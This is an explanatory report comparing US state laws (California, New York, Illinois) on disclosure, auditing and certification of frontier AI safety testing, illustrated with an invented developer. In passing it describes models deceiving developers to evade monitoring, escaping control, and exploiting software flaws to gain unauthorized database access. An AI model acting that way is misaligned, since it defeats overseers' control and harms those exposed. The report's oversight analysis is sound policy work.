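# Mandatory disclosure, audit and certification of AI safety testing: how jurisdictions compare

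## What do disclosure, audit and certification of AI safety tests mean?

Laws on AI safety testing require the developers of the most capable AI models to look for severe dangers in those models and to account for what they find. These dangers include help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, and loss of control over the model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws of this kind. China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have their own rules or arrangements, and the US Congress has proposals before it.

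Some regimes only require developers to publish information about their safety testing. Others call for an outside check or involve the state in the testing. The terms for these arrangements are unsettled, which makes the laws hard to compare. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, found that people often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The terms mean different things, and a company can pass one kind of check while badly failing another.

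### Which models and which companies

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition, under which a model is at the frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with the field, but it is awkward for legislators because a company needs to know whether a law will cover its model before training it, and the model can only be benchmarked afterwards.

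So most of these laws instead use training compute, the total number of calculations, or operations, a computer performs while training a model. The threshold in the US state laws is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The EU's is 10^25, a tenth as much. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take roughly a year to reach 10^26.

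Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using training compute. More compute has tended to mean a more capable model. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. But they want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute can trigger scrutiny but is too far removed from actual risk to determine whether a model is safe enough.

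A filter based on training compute can miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that did extra computing when answering. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. People also disagree about whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. The EU's law suggests counting artificial data and later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later training usually added around 1%. A year afterwards, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20%, with many observers expecting more, which weakens the case for the narrower count.

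A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models over time. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration first used the figure in 2023. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold is still workable if crossing it only requires a developer to test and report, but it would be a poor basis for banning a model.

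The US state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from the venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in the matter because it invests in AI start-ups, argues that a threshold based on training can't separate small companies from large ones because both are trying to build powerful models, while revenue shows which companies can afford the paperwork. That is true, but revenue doesn't measure danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale could train a very dangerous model and stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want rules that apply to companies, because some risks, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems, arise from how a developer runs its business and not from any single model. They suggest a threshold based on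 yearly spending on AI research or computing, which would cover the laboratory with no sales.

### What a safety evaluation looks like

A safety evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. One widely used example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions, many with images, about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

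Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer uses the result. Human experts averaged 22.1% on the test, and Anthropic had set that as the threshold for a notable score. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. For tests like this one, Anthropic took some scores from an earlier version of the model without harmlessness training, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. Anthropic considered this score alongside other automated tests and the ratings of experts who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help, then asked whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make and use a known weapon. It concluded that the model may have reached that point and applied the matching safeguards, including filters that monitor conversations in real time.

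The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the same two steps as normal practice: developers test for the dangerous ability and, if they find it, test the safeguards before deciding whether to release the model.

The virology questions measure what a model knows. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes that knowledge from the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Other tests measure what people achieve with a model's help, and their results can differ. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core steps for producing a virus, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. But in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,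 In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as an internet-only group on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. A law that requires only "test results" therefore leaves a developer considerable choice about which tests to use.

### From the test to the penalty

Every regime builds on the same steps. Someone runs a test, keeps a record of it, and summarizes the record in a statement. Someone else may check the statement. If the statement is false or is never made, the state can punish the developer.

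Larkfield, an invented developer, has revenue of $2 billion a year and a new model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It has published a safety framework, an account of how it finds, measures and reduces severe risks. In the framework, Larkfield promises to run the virology test before every release and, if the model beats the expert average of 22%, to add a filter that blocks detailed help with dangerous viruses. The model scores 45%. Engineers log the model version, the settings and every answer. Larkfield then publishes a paragraph reporting that the model beat the experts and that the filter is on.

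Suppose the filter runs in Larkfield's chat app, but a configuration error stops it from running on the service that Larkfield sells to other businesses. Nobody at the company has noticed. Whether anyone finds out depends largely on which of five legal instruments applies.

| Instrument | Who makes the statement | Who checks it | What the statement is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | The developer | Nobody beforehand; any reader afterwards | Which tests the developer ran, what it found and what it did about it |
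| Self-certification | The developer | Nobody beforehand; a regulator may ask later | That the developer or its product meets the rules |
| Compliance audit | An outside auditor | The auditor, against the law and the developer's own framework | Whether the developer did what it had to do and had promised to do |
| Adequacy assessment | An outside assessor | The assessor, by expert judgement | Whether the safety measures are good enough |
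| State testing or approval | A government body | The government's own testers or reviewers | How the model performs; under approval, whether the developer may release it |

**Public disclosure** makes Larkfield's paragraph available to readers, who can use such material to scrutinise a company's claims. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* used only public evidence to examine Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon. But readers of Larkfield's paragraph have no logs to compare it with. Its statement about the filter is false, and a regulator could punish Larkfield if the truth came out, perhaps through a customer or an employee. If Larkfield had truthfully published that it had no filter, a law requiring only disclosure would give the regulator no grounds to punish it.

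In **self-certification**, Larkfield goes beyond reporting facts and formally declares that its release meets the law. No outsider has checked the release, so the fault can remain, though whoever signs has a reason to question the engineers first. The name is slightly at odds with usage in the testing trade. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the international definition, uses "declaration" for a provider's own statement and reserves "certification" for a third party's. Under the same definition, a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

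A **compliance audit** is the instrument most likely to catch the missing filter. The auditor checks the configuration of each service against the promise in the framework and finds that one service breaks it. The auditor does not assess whether the promise was adequate, so Larkfield could still have passed if the filter had run everywhere and blocked almost nothing, or if the company had set its trigger at 90%.

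Those are questions for an **adequacy assessment**. The assessor might attack the filter and find that a patient user can get past it by rewording the request. The Frontier Model Forum describes several methods: repeating the developer's tests, reviewing whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon, or examining the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision. The assessor must then judge how much the filter can acceptably let through, which is hard because there is often no agreed standard. An adequacy assessment also doesn't automatically include a compliance audit. An assessor who tested only the chat app could evaluate the filter well and never learn that business customers were using the model without it.

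Under **state testing or approval**, officials assess the model themselves. Testing gives the government information, while approval also gives it a veto. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would go much further, allowing only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier models. In Larkfield's case, government virologists could test the model with their own questions, including some too sensitive to share with a company. But approval does not guarantee a new test. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, observe that the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical AI before it reaches the market, has largely relied on the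 companies' own benchmarks.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors in other industries sort checks by who performs them. A first-party check is done by the company itself, a second-party check typically by a customer, and a third-party check by someone independent of both. Writers on AI policy have borrowed these terms, but they disagree about which category a hired auditor belongs in.

If Larkfield pays a consultancy to audit its virology testing, sources differ on whether the audit is first-, second- or third-party. Under the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the audit is still first-party if the consultancy acts on Larkfield's behalf and under its direction, and third-party if the consultancy is independent. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes any auditor with a contract as second-party and counts only organisations with no such tie to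 the developer as third parties. Sources also classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC lists them among the second parties because they represent the users of a product, whereas Raji and colleagues give a regulator's review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit.

The US debate mostly uses the broad sense. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) applies "third-party assessment" to any arrangement in which outsiders assess, audit or verify an AI system. This usage is workable if readers remember that "third-party" in a statute does not by itself show who chose or paid the auditor, or whether an auditor in that position is reliable.

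### Why require disclosure, and why it may not be enough

The main argument for mandatory disclosure is that the developer knows more than anyone else. Larkfield has the model, the test logs and the engineers who read them, while the public and the state have only what Larkfield chooses to release. It also has a product to sell. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger with the tobacco industry, which paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while its own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. They add that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and the argument holds without that accusation. If legislators do not yet know how dangerous these models are, requiring the best-informed party to report is an easy way to find out and commits them to little else.

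The argument that disclosure is not enough starts with the evidence a company cannot safely publish. Suppose Larkfield wanted to prove that its filter works. The convincing evidence would be a full account of how the filter operates and which attacks it fails to stop, but publishing that account would help people get past it. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that many details of safety and security are rightly confidential, and that interpreting them takes expert judgement. An auditor can read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest, since the company that decides whether its model is safe enough is also racing to launch it. They doubt that outsiders should accept companies "checking their own homework". Many of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems,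 so they have a stake in the answer, but the point about confidentiality holds regardless of who makes it.

The history of tobacco supports the case for disclosure, because companies hid their research, but it also suggests that publishing evidence may not be enough. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was public in the 1950s, yet the first US warning on cigarette packs came only in 1966, after the industry had spent years trying to cast doubt on the link. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that claims need independent verification as well as publication, or "trust but verify".

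Brundage and colleagues concede that audits cost money and need meaningful standards to check companies against. Few such standards exist for frontier models, and CDT warns that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. In the meantime, an auditor often has to work from the developer's own published commitments. The auditor at Larkfield could call the missing filter a breach because the company had publicly promised to switch it on.

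## What must developers disclose about their tests in California and New York?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required a company like Larkfield to undergo an outside audit every year and barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. California's present law, SB 53, requires large developers to write down their safety rules and follow them, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check. New York has adopted nearly the same law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

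### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol precise enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would also have required the developer to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing.

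From 2026, an outside auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked the developer's compliance once a year. Such an audit could have caught Larkfield's missing filter. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report and given the state's Attorney General the full version on request. A senior executive would also have signed a yearly statement of compliance, so the bill combined self-certification with a compliance audit.

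In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", since a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of whether it was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology, and he raised no objection to audits.

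Newsom's objection about size also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year to the day after the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies that also have high revenue. The duties are much lighter than in the vetoed bill, but the law still does not cover the smaller models he had worried about.

### What the legislature took from the California Report

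After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern these models. In the resulting California Report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argued for "trust but verify", meaning disclosure backed by independent checks. The report took no position on any particular bill.

Developers were disclosing little. On a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score was 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about measures to reduce them. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more information about testing before release, including tests by outsiders. Readers should learn how much time and access the outside evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could publish. Without those details, the public may take a brief or restricted test as an assurance of safety.

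The report also recommended legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often prohibit research that would expose flaws. It proposed an incident reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, revised SB 53 to follow these recommendations, and for a few weeks it followed them closely. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes a bill that required developers to explain their testing "in specific detail" and publish the results. Developers also had to disclose each contracted evaluator's access and independence, and any constraints on the evaluation. The committee added yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing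 industry time to grow.

Most of that was gone by September. The committee's analysis for the second hearing, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the removal of the audits first among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Developers would now publish "summaries" of results instead of the results themselves. The only detail they would have to disclose about evaluators was the extent to which they were involved. Companies would send assessments of the risks from internal use of their models to the state in confidence, whereas the July bill would have made those assessments public.

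The legislature followed the report's advice on publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, but left out independent verification and the protection for outside researchers. It also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the report cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. Business groups quoted that passage in opposing the bill.

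The politics help to explain the result. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied even against SB 53, the lighter bill, and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The duties below come from the text Newsom signed, as it appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

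| Duty | Who it binds | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
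| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | At all times |

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The duties on smaller frontier developers are weaker than they appear in the table, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

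Almost everything in the law depends on the meaning of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Summaries often shorten this to 50 deaths, but serious injuries count too. The model must also do one of three things:

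- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Larkfield would therefore have to ask whether its model tells people more about viruses than the published literature does. The definition also became narrower on cyberattacks. The July bill covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack, while the final law covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. It appears not to cover a model that coaches a human hacker through a break-in if the human stays in charge. Many developers test for that ability anyway,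 but SB 53 doesn't seem to require them to report the results.

#### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten matters. Four of them concern testing directly. The developer must describe:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how it assesses them;
- the safeguards it applies in response to the results;
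- how it reviews the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- its use of third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

The other six are its use of national and international standards, procedure for updating the framework, security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), response to incidents, internal governance, and handling of risks from internal use.

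Larkfield chose the virology test and the 22% trigger itself, since the law does not set a threshold, name a test or specify a safeguard. Once Larkfield had published them, though, the law required it to follow them, so the missing filter breached state law as well as Larkfield's own promise.

#### The transparency report

When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer has to give only its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It does not have to include anything about safety testing in the report.

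A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Larkfield's paragraph about the virology test and the filter might well be enough if Larkfield added a sentence about outside evaluators, even if only to disclose that none were involved.

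SB 53 doesn't require Larkfield to state in the report which version of the model it tested, what settings it used or how many attempts it allowed. Unlike SB 1047, it also doesn't require the company to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. A reader who doubted the 45% score couldn't check it, and an investigator might find that the company had thrown the logs away without breaking this law.

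#### Risks from internal use

Developers often use a model inside the company for months before they sell it, so a report at release can come too late. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, such as the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

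The public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests. According to the committee's September analysis, business groups still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that the agency would have to protect them from criminals and foreign adversaries. The second objection is fair, since a collection of these summaries would show an attacker where each company thought it was weak.

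#### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, as the California Report recommended, but the agency must review only the developers' reports. From 2027 the agency will publish an anonymized summary each year.

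The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, including property damage alone if it exceeds $1 billion. Only one category doesn't require harm, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

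If thieves copied Larkfield's model but nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft or the missing filter. SB 1047 would have given the company 72 hours to report the theft. The same deadline would have applied to any critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, which may well describe the missing filter. SB 53's reporting rules therefore cover disasters better than the near misses that might help prevent them.

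The gap has become more important since the law passed. In a review of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that AI models have now exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Such an intrusion appears to fall outside the definition if nobody is hurt, the damage stays below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

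#### Redactions and false statements

A developer may black out parts of its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as the reasons for removal allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have entitled the Attorney General to see the full protocol on request, but SB 53 contains no such express right.

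The ban on false or misleading statements exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Larkfield announced that its filter was on when one service lacked it. Nobody at the company knew, so the statement was probably made in good faith. Whether it was also reasonable would depend on what the company had done to check. Larkfield would have a decent defence if engineers had checked every service and missed a fault, but a poor one if nobody had checked.

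However, the exception covers only statements. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no exception for honest mistakes, so Larkfield could be liable for the missing filter even if it is not liable for the false paragraph.

### Should developers write their own rules?

Larkfield is in trouble because it made a precise promise. Suppose a rival, Stonebridge, had published a framework under which it "considers relevant biological evaluations and applies appropriate safeguards". Stonebridge could release an equally capable model with no filter, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that it had violated its framework. Binding companies to whatever they write therefore gives their lawyers a good reason to make fewer specific commitments.

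*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly objects that SB 53 sets no minimum, so a company could announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company can also drop a promise by publishing a new policy. If Larkfield found its 22% trigger inconvenient, it could raise it to 60% and would have 30 days to publish the change and a justification. The law doesn't require advance notice or anyone's consent.

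Under SB 53, a large developer that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale must apply whatever safeguards its framework promises for such a case. If the framework promises nothing useful, SB 53 requires no other safeguards. ARI's further claim that a developer has no duty under SB 53 to reduce such a risk is slightly too strong.

The law limits how vague a framework can be, since it must address all ten matters, including thresholds. The Attorney General could argue that Stonebridge's sentence about "appropriate safeguards" doesn't describe a threshold. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, because the legislature removed the words "specific detail" from the bill in July 2025. More than a year later, Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed the frameworks should be as a choice California still faces in carrying out the law.

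The argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that nobody knows enough to write better rules into a statute. Tran observes that AI regulations often become outdated before they can take effect. If a legislature had required the virology test, with the expert average of 22% as the pass mark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 would now beat that mark by 36 points. The state would also be committed to measuring what models know, when the greater danger may lie in what people can do with them.

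Ziosi and colleagues argue that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, while acting too late can leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, so that lawmakers can use it in later laws. The review is not a detached assessment, because its lead writer also helped to write the 2025 report and two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, it describes SB 53 as a first step and calls for California to strengthen outside evaluation.

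In its letter supporting the bill, reproduced in the committee's September analysis, Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Requiring everyone to publish a framework reduces that pressure. Anthropic was already publishing one, so the law would burden it less than it would burden a rival that had published little. The argument is still reasonable, though it is weaker if a company under pressure can simply rewrite its framework.

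The defence is a good argument against fixed tests but a much weaker one against precise wording or outside checks, which don't require the state to choose a test. SB 1047 also let developers design their own testing procedures, but it required them to state their commitments objectively and let an auditor check whether they had kept them. An auditor can check Larkfield's promise about the filter whether the trigger is 22% or 60%, and can still check it after Larkfield moves to a better test.

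SB 53 gives government bodies few means of verifying what companies claim, although Ziosi and colleagues describe it as empowering them to do so. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General can sue, but the law creates no inspection program and no power to order an audit. ARI points out that enforcement will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. Newsom himself, in a remark quoted by ARI, said that the law "does a little, not enough".

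### How New York's law differs

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York already had a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

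Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with most of the text of California's law. Accounts of RAISE from 2025, including those by ARI and the California committee, therefore describe a version that will never take effect. The final version also omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

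The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53. It also has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same ten subjects for the framework, the same contents for the transparency report, and the same rules on redactions and false statements. A company that complies with California's law will therefore meet most of New York's requirements, though the two laws differ in some respects.

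One difference is that New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. Stonebridge's sentence about appropriate safeguards would therefore be harder to defend in New York. New York's statute doesn't define how much detail is enough, so the phrase will mean little until an official or a court applies it.

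New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both laws define an incident in the same narrow way and have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Business groups had complained that even 15 days might be too short to establish the facts, but both states let a developer amend its first report.

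New York also gives the job to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which large developers will fund. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and the people officials should contact, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The office registers the developer but doesn't examine or approve the model. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, while in California it only has to tell the state in writing.

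The most important difference may be that New York's office can adopt regulations to carry out the act, and can consider requiring developers to report or publish more. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. An office can revise a regulation faster than a legislature can revise a statute, which partly answers the worry that rules on testing will go out of date. New York's office could, for instance, make developers disclose how much access their outside evaluators had and who paid them, a requirement that California's legislature removed from SB 53.

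## Which US states call for outside auditors, and who may act as one?

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, and the requirement starts in 2028. California followed in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set rules for AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. Some press reports incorrectly say that they do.

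### The yearly audit in Illinois

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten subjects for the safety framework. The main addition is that large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they don't need an auditor. A minor addition requires large developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format.

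#### What the auditor examines

The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid false statements. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a developer reported its incidents. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act, which is broader than the act's wording.

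A careful auditor would find that Larkfield's business service lacks the filter, which breaches the framework. The auditor would also have to consider Larkfield's published claim that the filter was on.

The act doesn't require the auditor to check every service or run any test on the model. An auditor who only read Larkfield's policies and interviewed a few managers could miss the fault. The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, so a reader could at least see that such an audit was superficial. Like SB 53, the act doesn't require Larkfield to keep its test logs, so the auditor might have less to check.

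The auditor must also assess in detail the developer's "internal controls", the procedures a company uses to make sure people follow its rules. At Larkfield, one control might be a rule that no service can launch until a named manager has confirmed the filter works. The auditor must check whether the company has put senior staff in charge of carrying out its commitments and given them enough power to do so. Assessing these controls could be more useful than finding one missing filter, because a company without them will probably make the same mistake again.

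Illinois requires a compliance audit but not an adequacy assessment. A developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before release, but the auditor checks only whether the developer carried out the review as described.

#### What "substantial" compliance means

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The report must also describe and explain any "material deviations" and, where applicable, recommend improvements. The act defines neither phrase, so one auditor might decide that Larkfield had substantially complied because the filter ran on its main product and nobody had turned it off deliberately. Another might decide that a missing filter on a dangerous model ruled out substantial compliance, however well the company had done everything else.

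This vagueness is less harmful because auditors must describe material deviations. Even the first auditor would have to report the missing filter if it was material, and readers could then form their own opinion. The greater danger is that an auditor decides a fault is immaterial and leaves it out.

Auditors in Illinois will also have to decide every year whether a framework as vague as Stonebridge's meets Section 10's requirement to describe the developer's thresholds, although their answer won't bind a court. In California, that question may stay open until the Attorney General brings a lawsuit.

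#### Who may be the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm that brings in a few specialists could qualify. The auditor needs no licence or approval from the state, and the act has no procedure for disqualifying a bad auditor.

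The developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't clearly stop an auditor from selling the same company consulting services, and an auditor may still hope that a lenient report will win next year's contract. Other industries have long faced the question of whether such an auditor can be reliable.

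Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for checking a company's controls, but far fewer exist for checking its tests of dangerous capabilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which California business groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". The groups opposed a bill, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but Illinois will need several competent auditors within about a year.

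#### What the public and the state can see

The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for material that could help someone defeat a safeguard, but they make it harder for the auditor to keep evidence that would support a disputed finding.

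The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The redaction rules are the same as California's. The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer give them the same redacted copy, which California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have allowed. If Larkfield called the details of its missing filter a security secret, Illinois officials might learn that there had been a deviation without learning what it was. The audit wouldn't give them the evidence, though they could still investigate, and a judge might order the company to hand over the rest in a lawsuit.

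#### When the duties start

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Levi and colleagues and another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither source lists everything that starts in 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules. The enrolled text, which both chambers passed and sent to the governor, postpones only the framework and the audit, so transparency reports and incident reporting should also begin in 2027.

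| Date | What starts in Illinois |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statements, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| January 1, 2028 | Safety frameworks and yearly audits; a company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies |
| January 1, 2029 | The state's first yearly report on incidents |

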